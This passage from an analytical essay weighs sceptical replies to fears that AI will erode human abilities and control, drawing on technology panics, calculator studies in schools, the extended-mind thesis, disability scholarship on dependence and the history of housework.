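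Yudkowsky thinks that fiction misleads even people who don't believe it. Few viewers of the *Terminator* films hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the films gave for a nuclear attack by machines, but when someone mentions AI they still ask whether it will be like the film. That question starts from one elaborate possibility among an enormous number, without evidence for choosing it. He once caught himself defending a character in a novel because the man had been "crippled", then remembered that the man didn't exist. He writes that "remembered fictions rush in and do your thinking for you", which is close to Forster's complaint about second-hand ideas.

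The stories in the table have their own distortion. Each includes someone who notices that something is wrong, such as Kuno, Underhill, Byerley or Proteus, because a novel in which everyone was comfortable and nobody minded would have little plot. The stories therefore can't help settle whether real people would notice and resist a slow loss of control, the point on which Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues.

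The reply to Yudkowsky starts from his own point that an issue has to be "argued in its own right". A story can set out a mechanism that readers can then check without relying on the story. In Forster's, the committee that receives complaints won't tell Vashti whether anyone else has complained, and anybody can find out whether a real company or government department does the same. Seventy-four years after Forster, Bainbridge described operators who no longer understand their plant, and did so without inventing any characters.

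Yudkowsky's objection is strong against anyone who offers Vashti as proof of what chatbots will do to people. It hardly affects Russell, who could drop the cruise ship and keep his argument about apprentices, or Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't rely on a story. A subtler bias may remain, because mechanisms that make good stories get more attention than duller possibilities, such as people becoming slightly worse at many things and slightly better at nearly as many others.

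### Alarms that fade

Some sceptics point out that people have been raising this alarm for more than two thousand years. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered the art of writing to Thamus, king of Egypt, as a remedy for bad memory. Thamus answered that it would make people forgetful, because they would stop exercising their memories and rely on marks outside themselves. They would also appear to know a great deal while mostly knowing nothing. Socrates adds that a written text can only repeat the same words when questioned.

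Thamus was largely right that writing would weaken memory. Few literate people can recite an epic. The scholar Albert Lord, who studied Yugoslav singers able to compose thousands of lines as they performed, thought that learning songs from printed books destroyed this ability. But Thamus left out what people would gain from writing, including law codes, science and Plato's own dialogues. The example suggests that people can lose an ability and still be much better off, which is a more useful argument for sceptics than the claim that nothing was lost.

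The psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) traces more recent alarms. The number of radios in the United States rose from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. She compared some of them to chronic alcoholics. Many parents today would be glad to have their children listen to a radio play instead of using their phones.

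Orben thinks such panics go through four stages. The public starts to worry about a new device. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory left over from the last device. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and by then the public is worried about something newer.

Others have drawn a stronger conclusion. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from a Washington think tank, introduces Orben's subject by blaming "generations of fear mongers" who worried about everything from bicycles to email. The preprint *Avoiding Irrelevance* claims that early concerns about a technology have repeatedly proved exaggerated, and then wrong, once most people used it.

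Orben's account doesn't support so strong a conclusion. She cites research that found no increase in aggression among children who watched television, but in her cycle a worry usually ends because people move on to the next device. Some alarms were also correct. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but motorists all over the world used it anyway, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Such warnings eventually become regulations, which people seldom retell as stories, while the warnings about bicycles survive as anecdotes. A list of the alarms people remember will therefore contain too many false ones.

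Suppose we grant the sceptics that twenty earlier alarms of this kind were all false. Laplace's rule of succession would then give the next one a 1 in 22 chance of being true, or about 4.5%. That chance is low enough not to worry much about a new video game, but it is high for a loss that a society could never reverse. The rule also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones.

AI only partly resembles the panics Orben describes, which are mostly about children's leisure and the fear that it will lead to addiction, violence or illness. The main worries about AI concern adults, work and institutions, and a machine that does people's thinking for them is different from one that distracts them from thinking. One of her criticisms does apply. She blames panics partly on technological determinism, the belief that technology reshapes society while society can do little to steer technology.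 She cites a survey in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. Butler's arguments and parts of *Future Shock* rely on this belief, which may be partly self-fulfilling, since people who think they cannot steer technology have no reason to try.

### What calculators did to arithmetic

Researchers have tested the alarm about calculators in schools more thoroughly than most such alarms, and it is close to the present worry about chatbots. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), written for an English education charity, reviews two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One is by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) and the other by Aimee Ellington (2003). Together they covered 133 studies, mostly American.

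The important comparison is between pupils who had used calculators in lessons and pupils who had not, when neither group could use one in the test. In the 1986 analysis the calculator group did slightly better, by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past about five more classmates in every hundred. In the 2003 analysis the two groups' calculation skills were almost the same. When the calculator group could use calculators in the test, they did much better. Both analyses also found that the calculator group was a little better at solving problems and liked mathematics more.

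The results varied with age and ability. An earlier dissertation, Ellington's *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000), found that weak pupils of all ages got better at pencil-and-paper work after using calculators, while strong pupils were neither helped nor harmed. Hembree and Dessart found that one group, American pupils aged nine and ten, did worse by about 0.15 standard deviations. In international tests from 2007, countries that let children of that age use calculators freely scored lower than countries that restricted or banned them, but the pattern was reversed among pupils of about fourteen. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

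Teaching seems to matter more than the device. In an English project of the 1980s, children had calculators throughout primary school. Their teachers also taught them to do sums in their heads by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to judge when a calculator was worth using. A later comparison found that they were more fluent in arithmetic and used calculators less than children from other schools.

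Professional bodies have read this evidence differently. NCTM's *Calculator Use*, in which the American association of mathematics teachers summarises nearly 200 studies, reports no harm to pupils' skills. The association has encouraged calculators in classrooms since 1974, so it is not neutral, though Hodgen and colleagues largely agree with it. The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up* quotes a more cautious American panel from 2008, which warned that pupils would become less fluent to the extent that calculators kept them from learning to do sums automatically.

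The meta-analyses have the same gap as the experiments on AI. Ellington collected 307 results, but too few came from tests given some time after the lessons for her to say whether pupils retained what they had learnt.

These studies also tested calculators only alongside arithmetic lessons from a teacher, so they cannot show what would happen if calculators replaced those lessons.

A calculator also does less of the work than a chatbot. Suppose three pens cost £2.40 and a pupil has to find the price of seven. To use a calculator, she must first work out that she should divide by three and multiply by seven. A chatbot will answer £5.60 when given the question as written. The Turkish pupils who practised with ordinary ChatGPT could therefore skip work that a calculator would have left to them. The calculator studies give schools a reason to think that they can use AI without harm if they teach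 and test the skill separately, but they don't show that schools can avoid the harm without doing so.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers suggest a more radical reply. If a tool can be part of a person's mind, someone who relies on one may not have lost an ability.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can check whether a shape will fit by imagining it turned, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about a third of a second. Players often press the button for this purpose. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a chip in the player's brain turned the shape, we would call that thinking, and they see no good reason to withhold the word because the turning happens on a screen.

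Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address.

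On this view, a driver who uses satellite navigation can still find her way across her city, but the ability now belongs to her and the device together. One objection is that she might leave the device at home. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains also fail, in sleep, drunkenness and injury, and that it is enough for a tool to be reliably there when its owner needs it.

They also accept that taking the tool away would reduce a person's competence, just as losing part of her brain would. The theory therefore offers only limited reassurance to anyone worried about dependence. On this view, Otto loses part of his mind if he leaves his notebook on a bus. Someone who believes this should be more alarmed than other people when a company withdraws a product that its customers think with, or raises its price.

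Clark later applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), writing that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. The history of writing and slide rules supports his claim about human nature, but it doesn't show which combinations of person and machine are good.

A chatbot also fits the theory less well than a notebook does. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it is always with him, he can consult it easily, and he trusts its contents automatically. They add, less confidently, that he had consciously accepted each fact before writing it down. A chatbot on a phone meets the first two conditions, and for people prone to cognitive surrender it meets the third. The trust that misled Shaw and Nave's participants would therefore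 help to make a chatbot part of its user's mind, so a tool can be part of someone's mind without improving her thinking.

A chatbot fails the last condition. Otto wrote his own notes, but a person reading a chatbot's reply has usually never seen it before, and the company can change the model overnight. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* accepts that outside resources can become part of thinking, and adds that generative AI can change how a student does a task and how much of the work is her own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for work between what a person intends and what a tool merely extends. Someone who types half a sentence and accepts the program's ending has neither planned that ending nor looked it up.

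The extended mind is therefore a good answer to worries about AI that stores and finds what its users have put into it, such as a searchable diary, but a poor answer to worries about AI that supplies the ideas. It also does little to address Russell's fear, which concerns a whole society. A million people who think with one company's model can all lose it on the same day, which would hardly ever happen to a million people who each keep a notebook.

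### Needing help

Disability scholars object to the fear for a different reason, which is that much of it assumes that needing help makes a person less free. The British sociologist Michael Oliver, who used a wheelchair, argued in *The Politics of Disablement* (1990) that professionals measure independence by whether people can wash, dress and cook for themselves, while disabled people mean having control over their own lives. Gerben DeJong argued in a 1979 article on the American independent living movement that someone who can dress in 15 minutes with an assistant's help and then go to work is more independent than someone who takes two hours to dress alone and then has to stay at home.

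The philosopher Eva Kittay went further in *Love's Labor* (1999), arguing that everyone depends on others in infancy, that most people do so again in illness or old age, and that the adult who seems to need nobody usually has someone looking after him. On this view, Kuno is a strange model of a free person, because he exercises alone in his cell to become self-sufficient.

This argument is strong against Forster's narrator, but it does not support the humanoids in "With Folded Hands". In 1972 Robert Perske, an American who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, wrote about "the dignity of risk". He thought carers who protected people from every danger also took away their chance to live normally. Disabled people have spent decades opposing helpers who decide too much, so their movement defends dependence only where the person being helped is in charge.

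That condition can be applied to AI. A blind woman can now photograph a letter from her bank and have an app read it and answer her questions, when she might once have had to show it to a neighbour. She depends on the app and has more privacy and control than before, though she can't easily tell when it has misread a figure. The bank may also use a program to decide whether to lend her money. She cannot instruct or dismiss that program, so DeJong's argument doesn't cover it.

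Even a device that people control can fail them if somebody else has to maintain it. The American company Second Sight made a retinal implant that gave more than 350 blind people a rough form of vision. The company stopped making the implant in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that users were left with obsolete devices in their eyes and little hope of a repair.

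The history of housework offers a second defence of dependence. Most people in rich countries can no longer spin yarn, cure meat or wash sheets by hand, and few want to. According to the economist Valerie Ramey, American women of working age did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and about twelve hours less again by 2005. Servants and laundresses had provided much of the earlier comfort, so in many homes the machines replaced their drudgery.

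The machines alone did not free women from housework. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983) explains why housewives gained so little free time at first. Stoves saved men from chopping wood, but women went on cooking and were expected to produce more elaborate meals. Washing machines made laundry easier, so families changed their clothes more often, and housewives took over washing they had once sent out. Women gained more time after 1965, when many of them were taking jobs and men were doing more at home.

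The mechanisation of housework is a good precedent for AI that takes over dull tasks. People may be glad to forget how to fill in a tax return, and as with housework, they may spend the time they save meeting higher standards unless somebody changes what is expected of them. It is a weaker precedent for AI that takes over most work, because the women who stopped washing by hand could take jobs where employers needed them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when AI can do those jobs too.
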